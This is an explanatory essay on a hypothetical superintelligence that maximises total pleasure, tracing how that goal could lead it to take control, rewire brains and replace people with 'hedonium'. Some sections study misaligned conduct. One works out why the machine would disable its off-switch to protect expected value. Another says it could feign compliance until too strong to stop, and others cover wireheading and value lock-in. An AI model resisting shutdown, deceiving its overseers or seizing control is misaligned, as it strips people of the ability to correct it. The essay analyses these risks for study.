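# A hedonistic utilitarian superintelligence: what it would do, and where the goal holds or fails

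## The scenario and the ideas behind it

A hedonistic utilitarian superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any person, whose one final goal is to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers treat it as a thought experiment. It combines an old moral theory with the power to carry it out in full, which no reformer or government has had.

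Suppose that such a machine exists and has gained lasting control of the world, so that no army or election can remove it. It isn't cruel and has no desire for power or glory. It counts a child's fever, a hen's broken leg and a dull afternoon as losses, and a good joke or a warm bath as gains, and it weighs them all on the same scale. It values laws, forests, friendships and human bodies only for the feelings they lead to. The machine will look after people if they turn out to be the best available source of pleasure, but its goal gives it no reason to keep them if something else is better.

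### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean whatever is good for someone in itself. Money doesn't count, because it is good only for what it buys. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) traces this division to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. They mean pleasure broadly: solving a problem or helping a friend counts, as well as food and sex. Health, knowledge and freedom count only as causes of good feeling. A being's net welfare is its pleasure minus its suffering over a period, and for a hedonist that figure settles how well the period went for it. (A population's net welfare is the same figure for all its members together.)

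On desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever find out. Many parents would rather have a living, happy child they wrongly believe is dead than a dead child they wrongly believe is thriving. The first situation feels far worse, but it fulfills the parent's wish. Objective-list theorists think several things are good for people regardless of how they feel about them, commonly including friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as happiness.

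Suppose the machine puts a schoolteacher into permanent bliss by pleasure stimulation, which means producing pleasure directly with drugs, electrodes or other changes to the brain. She had wanted to finish raising her daughters. A hedonist will say that her life has never gone better, if the bliss is real and lasts. A desire theorist will reply that she has lost what she wanted, but this reply is weaker if the machine can also replace her desires with ones it can easily satisfy. An objective list theorist will say that she has one good in abundance and has lost most of the others. This view has a difficulty too, because someone who has friends, learning and achievements but is miserable and cares for none of them doesn't seem to be doing well either.

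Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of hedonism. He imagined a device that gives its user any experiences they like while they float in a tank with electrodes on the brain, and he expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it. Those who refuse because they want to have real friends and actually do things are leaning towards value pluralism, the view that several things are good in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom.

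In ordinary life the three theories recommend much the same things, since friends, health and freedom tend to make people happy. But their recommendations could diverge for a superintelligence. The chapter *Theories of well-being* (2023) in the online textbook *An Introduction to Utilitarianism* concludes that whether our descendants get a utopia or a dystopia may depend on which theory is correct.

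### From one life to all of them

Hedonism about wellbeing doesn't by itself imply how anyone should act. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, breaks classical hedonistic utilitarianism into three claims: our fundamental obligation is to make the world as good as we can; the world gets better just when the creatures in it become better off; and creatures become better off just when their balance of pleasure over pain grows. To turn this into a goal for a machine, one has to specify what "impartial", "total" and "maximise" mean.

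"Impartial" means that equal amounts of pleasure count equally, no matter who feels them or when. A stranger counts as much as a neighbour, and a pig's pain counts as much as a person's pain of the same strength. A digital mind's feelings count in the same way, if it has any.

"Total" means adding up welfare across beings. *Types of Utilitarianism*, another chapter of the same textbook, says that classical utilitarianism is distinguished from other utilitarian theories by its combination of hedonism and the total view of population ethics. On the total view, an extra happy life makes the world better even if nobody already alive gains from it. A machine that maximised total welfare would therefore keep adding happy beings, including those with merely average welfare, whom a machine that maximised average welfare would have no reason to add.

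Maximising is also a choice. Satisficing utilitarians ask only for an outcome that is good enough, whereas a maximiser will give up a very pleasant world for a slightly more pleasant one.

With these words in place, the goal fits on one line:

V = Σᵢ ∫ [ pᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t) ] dt

Here i ranges over every sentient being that ever exists, and pᵢ(t) and sᵢ(t) are the intensities of that being's pleasure and suffering at time t. The integral adds up the moments of each life, and the sum adds up the lives. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest V. A machine that is unsure of the results would choose the plan with the highest expected V, weighting each possible result by its probability. This all assumes that pleasure and suffering can be measured on a common scale and compared between beings.

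The formula doesn't protect any particular individual. If a person's remaining life would have held 10 units of net welfare, and the machine painlessly replaces that person with two new beings who will have 6 units each, V rises by 2. An empty universe scores zero, so it ranks below any world with more pleasure than suffering and above any world with more suffering than pleasure.

Negative utilitarians think reducing suffering matters more than creating pleasure, or is all that matters, so they change the expression inside the brackets. Multiplying sᵢ(t) by a weight greater than 1 can express the milder views. The strictest views drop pᵢ(t) altogether, which makes zero the highest possible score.

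### The machine and its supergoal

The modern picture of the agent comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it could only play chess, and companies, because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop technologies such as fine-grained control of human mood and motivation and the copying of human minds onto computers, both of which would be useful to a machine trying to increase pleasure.

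An AI's supergoal, or top goal, is the goal it pursues as an end in itself and from which all its other goals derive. Bostrom saw no reason to assume that a superintelligence would have humanlike motives, and gave the example of one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that a machine with a clearly identified top goal would not knowingly give it up, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved.

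Bostrom proposed philanthropy, or "friendliness", as the supergoal, rather than pleasure. He thought the benefits should reach every human being in substantial measure, and probably many animals too. If the benefits are vast, he reasoned, it matters less exactly how they are divided than that everybody gets some, because even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. A machine that maximises V guarantees nobody a share. Bostrom also left much of the content of friendliness open, since people could ask the superintelligence to estimate what they themselves would think after long and careful reflection. A pleasure supergoal fixes the answer in advance. He also warned of a "false utopia" that might attract us now but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". Much of the dispute is about whether a world of maximal pleasure would be a false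 utopia.

Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival. It would then be a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a machine could be a singleton. A singleton can solve problems that competing powers cannot, such as arms races, but if it goes bad, no outside society is left to overtake it, inspire a revolt or take in refugees. Bostrom added that good enough surveillance and mind control might make a singleton "perpetually stable". A stable singleton with a fixed supergoal would bring about value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it.

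The machine might also fail to pursue its goal at all because of wireheading, in which an AI raises its own reward signal, or its measure of success, without achieving what the signal was meant to track. Some writers also use the word for people with electrodes in their brains, but the two cases differ because pleasure stimulation does make a person feel pleasure, while an AI that tampers with its own score may not produce any pleasure anywhere.

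### From Bentham to hedonium

The arithmetic dates back to Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which declared mankind subject to "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", defined the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests, and applied the principle to every measure of government as well as to private acts. A later chapter gives a procedure for adding up the values of all the pleasures an act produces for one person, subtracting those of the pains, doing the same for everyone else affected, and totalling the results. Bentham's "intensity", "duration" and "extent" (the number of people affected) correspond to the height of the curve, the integral and the sum in the formula, and his "certainty" corresponds to probability. The formula omits his "propinquity", the nearness of a pleasure in time, because the machine is impartial between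 moments. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before each decision. He offered it as a standard to approach, and a superintelligence could approach it much more closely than a legislator could.

The idea of the ruler comes from two works of fiction. *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) describes a world state that conditions people to suit their duties and gives them the drug soma to relieve any unpleasantness that remains. The Controller, Mustapha Mond, tells an outsider called the Savage that two or three half-gramme tablets now do what once took years of moral training. A compulsory monthly flood of adrenalin substitutes for danger. When the Savage says he wants God, poetry, real danger and freedom, Mond replies that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the right to cancer, hunger and typhoid. The Savage claims them all. Mond is not a pure utilitarian,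 since he defends his system for its stability as much as for its pleasures.

Jack Williamson came closer to the present scenario with "With Folded Hands", a novelette in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Small black robots, all controlled by one brain on a distant planet, arrive in an American-style town to "serve and obey, and guard men from harm". One of them tells the salesman Underhill that they exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind. They take over his business, then the police, then driving, which they consider too dangerous for humans. They forbid suicide and operate on the brains of people who resist, who then live happily. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the central brain and fails. After surgery, he says he is content. The robots are a singleton with a benevolent supergoal that their maker cannot revise. However, their goal includes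 safety as well as happiness and covers only humans, so they have no reason to replace anyone.

That further step needed the idea that human beings might be a poor use of matter. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, set out this idea in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. The Sun puts out far more energy than life on Earth uses, and nervous systems use only a small part of life's share. Efficient computers might run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy, and one could then cut conscious software down to the features that yield the most pleasure per unit of energy. Shulman called computing matter of this kind "hedonium", and its opposite, built for the most pain, "dolorium". More generally, hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources used. If a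 civilisation used even a modest part of a galaxy for it, all human and animal life would add a negligible amount to the total pleasure and pain.

Shulman's default guess was that hedonium would yield as much pleasure per joule as dolorium would yield pain. People tend to think that the worst pains outweigh the best pleasures, which he attributed to evolution: an animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from one mating, so the pain is stronger than the pleasure. A designed mind need not have this imbalance. Simon Knutsson replied that the comparison leaves out the resources needed to create the hardware and software, which could be lower for pain. This matters less for a singleton that isn't trying to make dolorium than for rivals who might threaten one another with it. Shulman's argument also assumes that software can be conscious. If it can't, the machine would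 have to make hedonium from something more like living brain tissue, and the advantage over ordinary animals might be much smaller.

### Three futures from one idea

Depending on the facts, and on how exactly one writes the goal, the machine might bring about three very different worlds.

The superintelligence might keep humans alive and make them happy. Huxley and Williamson pictured this kind of future with less advanced technology. There would be no disease or poverty, and the machine would set people's moods through medicine, virtual worlds or pleasure stimulation. This outcome is likely if only brains like ours can feel, or if the designers wrote the goal to cover only people who already exist.

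The superintelligence might replace people with happier minds. These could be digital minds with rich lives, including friendships and projects of their own, or they could be hedonium, which contains only what pleasure requires. On the total view, replacement is better whenever the new minds would produce more net welfare from the same resources, after subtracting any suffering caused by the changeover. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, defends this outcome as the right aim for AI. It argues that people who object that the blissful beings would not be human are confusing humanity with consciousness, and gives the example of humanity drifting genetically into a new species over a million years. That example supports the claim that species membership isn't what matters, but it doesn't show that only pleasure matters, since the new species would presumably still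 have friends and plans.

Or the machine might end sentient life to stop suffering. With V as defined above, it would do so only if it expected every future it could bring about to contain more suffering than pleasure, which is hard to believe of an agent that can easily produce pleasure. If V counted only suffering, no universe would be better than an empty one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described a benevolent AI that reaches a similar conclusion. Replacement and extinction might look the same to the people alive at the time, but a hedonistic utilitarian would value them very differently.

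### Where opinions divide

People who think about these futures broadly hold one of four views. Some accept hedonistic utilitarianism and conclude that a world of maximal pleasure would be the best possible, even if it were made of hedonium. Others put ending suffering first. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) shows why this view need not lead to extinction, since a superintelligence might cause suffering on an astronomical scale but might also prevent it. Value pluralists object that pleasure is not the only good, so a machine that maximises it would destroy much that is worth having. A fourth group holds that people should govern their own lives. Their objection concerns who may decide, so it stands even if hedonists are right about wellbeing.

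Part of this disagreement is about values, which experiments won't settle. But the four views also differ on five questions that evidence can help answer, at least to some degree. Can drugs or brain stimulation keep people happy for long, or does the effect wear off? Can anyone define and measure pleasure well enough for a machine to maximise it? Would the machine keep its goal, or would it tamper with its own reward signal, which is known as wireheading? Would replacing wild nature reduce suffering, which depends largely on whether wild animals' net welfare is negative? And what does the world lose if it is run for a single goal for ever? A convinced hedonist may answer that it loses nothing of value, but anyone with some doubt about hedonism has to weigh the chance that the goal is mistaken and nobody will be able to correct it.

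## What the goal would tell the machine to do

The four views all concern the same machine, so it helps to work out first what it would do. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) approached the question with a story in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. An unstoppable genie tells you that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them throughout the universe, without exception, until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone suggests to it. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows instructions exactly, with results nobody intended.

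The genie has two properties. "Superpower" means it can reshape the world so freely that it will reach its goals by efficient methods nobody expected. "Literalness" means it recognises only precise specifications and lacks the common sense people use to interpret one another's requests. If its goal is hedonistic utilitarianism, Muehlhauser and Helm expect it to gather all available resources and fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible.

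This outcome is far from what Bentham proposed, but it can be derived from the formula for V in four steps. The machine secures control, alters brains, includes animals in the same sum, and finally replaces everyone with hedonium. Each step needs its own assumption, so someone who dislikes the conclusion can look for an assumption that fails or reject V itself.

### Securing control

The machine in this scenario already has lasting control, but the goal would give it a reason to seek control even if it had none. Suppose it expects V to be 1,000 units if it stays in charge and 100 if people switch it off and run things themselves. A one-in-ten chance that they switch it off then lowers the expected V by 90 units. The machine will disable the switch if doing so causes less than 90 units' worth of fear and anger. Losing an election to people with other plans would lower V in the same way.

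The calculation above relies only on the machine's goal. In a commentary on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher makes the general argument that more resources will usually help a superintelligence to reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called this kind of worry a projection of "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, a post that Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him at length. Pinker is right that intelligence alone gives a machine no wish to rule, but this machine also has a goal to pursue.

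This assumes that the machine expects to produce more pleasure than people would, even after subtracting the suffering that a takeover causes, and that it is sure of its goal. A machine that doubted whether V was worth maximising might treat a person's attempt to switch it off as a sign that it had made a mistake, and let the person do it.

Freedom would then matter only for the pleasure it produces. That might be a lot of pleasure, since people like to choose their own work and partners and tend to resent orders, though how much freedom adds to happiness is partly an empirical question. So the machine might leave town councils alone but take away armies, and it would let a woman run a failing bakery if she enjoyed it. But a convincing illusion of choice would count for just as much as real choice.

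### Changing brains instead of circumstances

If a man has been lonely since his wife died, the machine could find him a flat near his brother and introduce him to people he might like, which would take months and might not work. Or it could alter his brain so that an ordinary evening at home feels wonderful. Both would raise his pleasure, and the formula includes nothing else, so the machine will choose whichever gives more pleasure for the resources used.

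Muehlhauser and Helm drew on neuroscience to suggest how the second method might work. According to the research they cite, a sensation becomes pleasant only when small brain regions called hedonic hotspots, in the ventral pallidum and elsewhere, add a "pleasure gloss" to it. With advanced drugs, surgery or nanotechnology, a machine could apply the maximum gloss to everything a person feels. It could save further effort by restructuring brains so that one experience gets all the gloss. They suggest lying immobile on the ground, which would take few resources to provide. People in that state wouldn't need cities, holidays or town councils, so most of the freedoms that survived the first step would lapse at the second.

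This step assumes that pleasure can be produced without its usual causes and that the effect lasts. If brains adapt and stimulation stops working after a while, the machine would have to go back to arranging people's circumstances or find a way to remove the adaptation. Evidence on drugs and electrodes is relevant here.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a machine built to satisfy human desires, rather than to maximize pleasure, would probably also rewire us. People's desires conflict, and each person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no arrangement of the world could satisfy them all. The machine could satisfy everyone more easily by making them want only to lie quietly on the ground.

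### Animals and ecosystems

The goal covers the pleasure and suffering of every sentient being, so the machine would include hens, herring and perhaps beetles in the same calculation as humans. Many people would welcome its first acts. With few resources, it could end the suffering of hens with broken legs in crowded sheds, for instance by growing meat without animals.

The goal would apply to wild nature too. A wood's age, beauty and rare orchids add nothing to V unless some creature enjoys them. The machine could feed the deer in winter and control their numbers with contraception, change the deer so that injuries hurt less, or clear the wood.

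This requires knowing which animals feel, how strongly, and whether their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, which researchers dispute. The last question matters less than one might expect, because the machine could end up clearing the wood either way. Clearing it serves the goal if the wood's total is negative, even with nothing to put in its place, and a positive total protects the wood only until the machine finds a use for the same land and sunlight that yields more pleasure on balance.

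### Replacing everyone

The same goes for people, whose matter and energy might yield far more pleasure if the machine rearranged them into Shulman's hedonium.

Bostrom suggested that an AI with hedonism as its final goal might first make computronium (matter organised as well as possible for computation) and then use it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. It might simulate only reward circuitry and drop memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (roughly, the ability to plan and control one's attention). It might also skip the lower-level workings of neurons, store the results of common computations instead of running them each time, or let many minds share most of their computing machinery.

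What remains would be hard to recognise as somebody. It couldn't remember the previous moment, look forward to the next one, or say that it was happy. A consistent hedonist has to reply that none of this matters as long as it feels pleasure.

A rough calculation shows why the machine would find replacement attractive. The United Nations' *Energy Statistics Yearbook* puts the world's total energy supply in 2023 at 612,629 petajoules. That is 75.7 gigajoules for each of about 8.09 billion people, or an average of 2,400 watts per person. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives a figure for 2025 equivalent to about 2,300 watts per person, but it counts only commercially traded fuels.

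Suppose a person experiences 1 unit of net pleasure an hour, and a minimal mind running on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, experiences 10.

Person: 1 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 0.0004 units per watt

Minimal mind: 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 units per watt

The minimal mind is 1,200 times as efficient. The energy that now supports 8 billion people could run about 970 billion such minds. Both pleasure figures are assumptions. Nobody has measured either, and nobody knows whether a 20-watt machine can feel anything.

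The energy figure also overstates the minimal mind's advantage. About two-thirds of primary energy is lost as heat before it does any useful work, as Evans and Nam (2026) note in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Counting only the useful third, a person uses 800 watts and the advantage falls to a factor of 400. It falls much further if the machine has already taken the second step. A person lying still in bliss needs little more than food, at around 100 watts. If that person also has 10 units of pleasure an hour, the minimal mind is only five times as efficient (ignoring the energy needed to grow the food). So most of the advantage over present-day people comes from doing without cars, heating, factories and so on. The machine could get much of it without killing anyone, but a maximiser would still take the remaining fivefold gain.

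The minimal minds could feel far less than the stipulated 10 units of pleasure and still match people. At 2,400 watts, a person uses as much power as 120 of these minds, so each mind would need less than a hundredth of a person's pleasure. The exchange could be justified even if the minds probably feel nothing. If the machine must make a single, final choice and maximizes expected V, a chance of just over 1 in 1,200 that they feel 10 units would be enough. A careful machine would study consciousness first, because a mistake would leave a universe without pleasure.

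The fourth step assumes that something much simpler than a person can feel pleasure, that the total view of population ethics is correct, and that a thousand identical minds contain a thousand times the pleasure of one. If exact copies added nothing, the machine would have to make each mind slightly different. And if minds share most of their machinery, as Bostrom suggests they might, it isn't obvious how many minds there are.

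Utilitarians usually have good practical reasons to oppose killing. Killers cause terror and grief, they get the facts wrong, and other people retaliate. But Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism would make it right to kill and replace everyone for even a slight gain in well-being. The practical reasons would lose most of their force for a superintelligence that nobody could resist, because it could kill painlessly and without warning.

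### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom was reluctant to accept this outcome. He imagined an AI that works out what is objectively right, finds that it is hedonistic utilitarianism, and acts accordingly, which would probably mean that "we all die". He then proposed a compromise in which the AI would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep one small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure. He thought someone could prefer this compromise and still place great weight on morality.

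Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that they could. What happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way. There, he says, one might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ beings who would be happier still. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be far worse than every wrong act in history put together. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's liking for the preserve, but he objects that one can't choose it and also claim to be following the doctrine.

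The machine would agree with him about the doctrine. A galaxy's worth of pleasure is a very large amount, even if it is a tiny share of what is available, so if people want a preserve, they have to write it into the goal.

### Where the chain stops

Designers could instead limit the sum from the start to human beings alive on the day they switch the machine on. The fourth step would then fail, because a new mind's pleasure would not count. Animals would matter only where people care about them. The first two steps would still apply. The machine would take control, and it would have strong reason to keep each of those people in bliss for as long as it could, perhaps using distant stars for fuel. It would have no reason to add children, except to please their parents. The designers would also have to define what makes somebody the same person over time, since otherwise the machine might replace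 a brain bit by bit with something that runs on less power.

We could also bound the goal, so that the machine stops once V reaches some generous figure. According to the IEET commentary, Bostrom answers with the example of an AI that must make a million paperclips. If it reasons sensibly, it never becomes completely certain that it has finished, so it keeps making paperclips, or builds a vast computer to check its count, to reduce the chance of error slightly. A machine with a pleasure target could use people's resources for the same reason. We could tell it to stop at 95 per cent confidence instead, but Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it will reach 95 per cent by a method we would find sensible. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of this, because it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before we can ignore it.

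Bostrom's argument is strongest against an agent that has no reason to limit its use of resources or effort. If the goal penalizes large changes to the world, a tiny gain in certainty may not justify making them. *Superintelligence 12* mentions related remedies, including short time horizons and risk aversion, which would make huge building projects less attractive. None of them guarantees safety, but a bounded goal of this sort could plausibly stop the machine well short of making hedonium.

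The designers could also add a ban on killing, but Muehlhauser and Helm are pessimistic about such rules. If the rule sits outside the machine's goals, they argue, the machine will treat it as an obstacle and might delete the code that contains it or build a second machine without it. If the rule is part of the goals, somebody has to define words like "harm" and "human", and a superintelligence will find any loophole in the definitions.

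The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half is less so. If "never kill" is one of the machine's own goals, the machine has the same reason to preserve it as any other goal. And if the machine maximises pleasure, its designers must already have defined pleasure, which may be harder to define than death. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* similarly argued that if an AI can't understand "without killing people", there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips".

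Even a well-defined ban would block only part of the fourth step. The machine could discourage births, wait for the last people to die of old age, and build hedonium everywhere else in the meantime. It could also carry out the first two steps in full. The designers would also have to specify whether the ban protects animals such as deer.

### A misread wish and a doctrine followed correctly

Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a result satisfies the words of a goal but defeats its purpose. An AI told to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out tampering with the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make us happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

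Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, collect these examples along with two from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. An AI told to make all people happy might lobotomise everyone, or it might kill everyone, because then no one would be unhappy. They think part of the trouble is that "happy" poorly describes what people want. Psychologists have broader measures of wellbeing, one of which covers engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement as well as positive emotion. A person with electrodes in her brain or a fixed grin would score badly on most of these. But they concede that a better word isn't enough. An AI told to make all people flourish might secretly kill people until only a few were left, all of them unaware and flourishing.

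Hedonium doesn't depend on a machine taking its instructions too literally, though it is easily confused with cases that do, partly because Muehlhauser and Helm's genie is both literal and superpowerful. When a mother says she wants her children to be happy, she means something that includes their friendships and their grasp of what is going on around them, so a machine that wires up their brains hasn't done what she meant. A hedonistic utilitarian who writes down V and means it has left those things out on purpose, so a machine that fills the galaxy with minimal blissful minds has done exactly what she meant. To tell the cases apart, we can imagine showing the result to whoever set the goal, with time to understand it. The mother would be horrified, while the utilitarian might be surprised, and perhaps sad for herself, but would have to call it a success by her own theory.

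But the hedonist has her own reasons to fear that the machine will be given the wrong definition of happiness. Bostrom points out that programming languages contain no basic term for "happiness", so a programmer who wants an AI to value it must define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine whose definition of pleasure covers anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. It might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny programs, each setting its own signal to the highest number it can hold. If those programs feel nothing, the hedonist has lost everything she values. The shortcuts Bostrom lists carry the same danger, because a stored table might preserve the pattern that the machine defines as pleasure without producing any pleasure.

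### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Bostrom argues that a machine told to "make us happy" might put electrodes in our brains even if it understood that its programmers didn't mean that. People often object that a machine clever enough to rewire every brain on Earth would surely understand what they meant. But its final goal is to make us happy, as its code defines that, and "not to do what the programmers meant". Knowing what they meant would be useful to it mainly for keeping them calm. It could behave as they hoped until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and then do what its goal had favoured all along. Danaher thinks this last suggestion has a drawback, since if we take it seriously, we can learn very little from an AI's good behaviour.

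Other critics doubt that anybody would build an AI this way. Danaher mentions Richard Loosemore, who argues that the problem assumes one particular kind of AI. Aliman and Kester side with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doesn't regard perverse instantiation as a general truth about superintelligence. Goertzel says that short summaries of human values have their usual meanings only within human culture.

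Much depends on how the machine gets its goal. If programmers fix a definition of happiness in code and the machine later learns what people mean by the word, the coded definition need not change to match, and Bostrom is right. If the machine's goal is to do what people mean, and it uses everything it knows about them to work that out, greater intelligence should make it safer. Today's language models take instructions in ordinary words and usually interpret them as intended, which makes crude misreadings like the frozen smile less likely than they seemed in 2014. But a machine could still understand a request without being motivated to fulfil it.

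None of this helps with V. A machine that did exactly what its makers meant would still take the four steps if they meant hedonistic utilitarianism and the assumptions about minds and pleasure hold. Its makers might see the result and wish they had meant something else. The machine would know that by then, but it would have no reason to let them change the goal.

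## The case that this would be the best possible future

A hedonist who has considered all four of the machine's steps can still approve of the result. To persuade anyone else, she needs one argument that only pleasure is good and another that it should be added up across beings without limit.

She might first ask people to picture the outcome properly. Hedonium sounds like a warehouse of humming boxes, and "pleasure" suggests chocolate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, thinks it foolish to be scornful on these grounds. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith writes that the best possible pleasure would appear to anyone who felt it "not as a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip" but as something vast, full of laughter and love. Every moment of it would be better to live through than the best moment of anyone's life so far. (That a mind without memory or language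 could feel anything of the kind is a further assumption.)

### How we might know that pleasure is good

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick asked readers to separate things like knowledge from the conscious experiences that go with them, and to consider "in a cool hour" whether the things alone are worth having. He thought they are not, and that we can justify the importance we give them only by the happiness they bring to sentient beings. He would say that the perfect accuracy of a catalogue of mosses is worth nothing if nobody will ever read or use the catalogue, and many people would agree.

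G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Sidgwick had not put the question fairly. Even if knowledge is worthless without a conscious mind, it doesn't follow that understanding mosses is valuable only for the pleasure it gives. A violin needs a bow to make music, but the bow doesn't make the music by itself.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, concedes that hedonism clashes with most people's moral intuitions. He argues that we shouldn't trust those intuitions. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

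1. When people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. Ordinary moral intuition is unreliable, because it produced most of the errors.
5. Looking inward at our own experience is reliable, and it shows us that pleasure is good.

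If nothing else passes the test, our only moral beliefs should be that pleasure is good, that displeasure is bad, and whatever follows from these.

Sinhababu illustrates the second premise with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that because other people's moral beliefs are full of mistakes, ours probably are too, even if we think we are right where the Greeks were wrong. He compares this to believing that you have an appendix, which you have never seen, because other people have one.

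On the fifth premise, he says that just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that their experience of yellow is bright, someone feeling pleasure can notice that it is good. Exactly the same experience would be just as good in another person, so the argument supports everyone's pleasure, not only one's own. He adds, as a conceptual truth, that a state of affairs is better insofar as it contains more good.

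The first premise assumes that morality is objective, which Sinhababu doesn't try to prove. He also admits that nobody can say exactly how much disagreement the second premise needs. Some moral disputes come from disputes about facts, but he points out that people's moral views often shape what they believe about the facts. For example, people who thought men should rule women found it easy to believe that women were less rational.

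The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which Carlsmith attacks directly. If I know exactly what a hot bath feels like, I know a fact about my experience. To say that the feeling is good, in the sense that anyone has a reason to bring it about, is to make a further claim. If goodness is something over and above the natural world, knowing what a feeling is like gives me no access to it. If it is a natural property, I still have to work out which one the word "good" picks out, and I can't do that by paying close attention to the feeling.

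Sinhababu tries to close this gap with a theory that good things are those that hope and delight represent accurately. When I feel sad with a sad friend, my feeling represents hers by resembling it. Hope and delight are pleasant, so they represent pleasure in the same way. But he states this theory without defending it, and it is open to doubt. A father who is delighted that his daughter survived an operation seems to be delighted about his daughter, not about an amount of pleasure.

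Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that we should doubt other goods, not that we should deny them. The formula for V gives friendship a value of exactly zero, apart from the pleasure it brings, and doubting that friendship is good in itself isn't enough to justify that figure.

### What evolution can explain

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add an argument from evolution in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), their defence of Sidgwick. We would expect natural selection to make us care about ourselves, relatives who share our genes, and people who might return a favour. So we would probably feel that our own children matter more whether or not they do. But it is not obvious why selection would produce the belief that a stranger's good counts as much as one's own, since acting on it usually leaves an animal with fewer descendants. Perhaps we reached that belief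 by reasoning.

If this is right, it weakens some common objections to the machine. Evolution would lead us to object that the machine would be replacing *our* grandchildren, whether or not that objection was sound. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) call their argument "persuasive but not decisive" in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to critics.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, had objected to an earlier version of this argument. The principle that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for people, and evolution easily explains our beliefs about that. An animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, "pain is bad" should be among the first we reject, while the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation might survive. A hedonist can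 reply that pain really is bad and that evolution happened to lead us to the truth, but a parent can defend special duties to children in the same way.

Sinhababu replies that evolution made introspection accurate because animals need to know what they are experiencing. Our belief in pleasure's goodness would then be a by-product of a reliable faculty. Kahane anticipated something like this too, and distinguished knowing what pain is like from knowing that it is bad. Evolution could have made us accurate about what pain is like without making us accurate about whether it is bad. So the evolutionary argument can't support the fifth premise, because it already depends on that premise.

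Hedonists still have the advantage that almost nobody seriously doubts that agony is bad, and most lists of good things include pleasure. This makes pleasure the least disputed good, but the machine's goal requires it to be the only one.

### Adding up small pleasures

Suppose ten billion people each have 1,000 units of net welfare over their lives, or 10 trillion units altogether. In another world, 11 trillion people have 1 unit each, so their lives are barely worth living. On the total view, the second world is better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and looked in vain for a satisfactory theory that avoids it.

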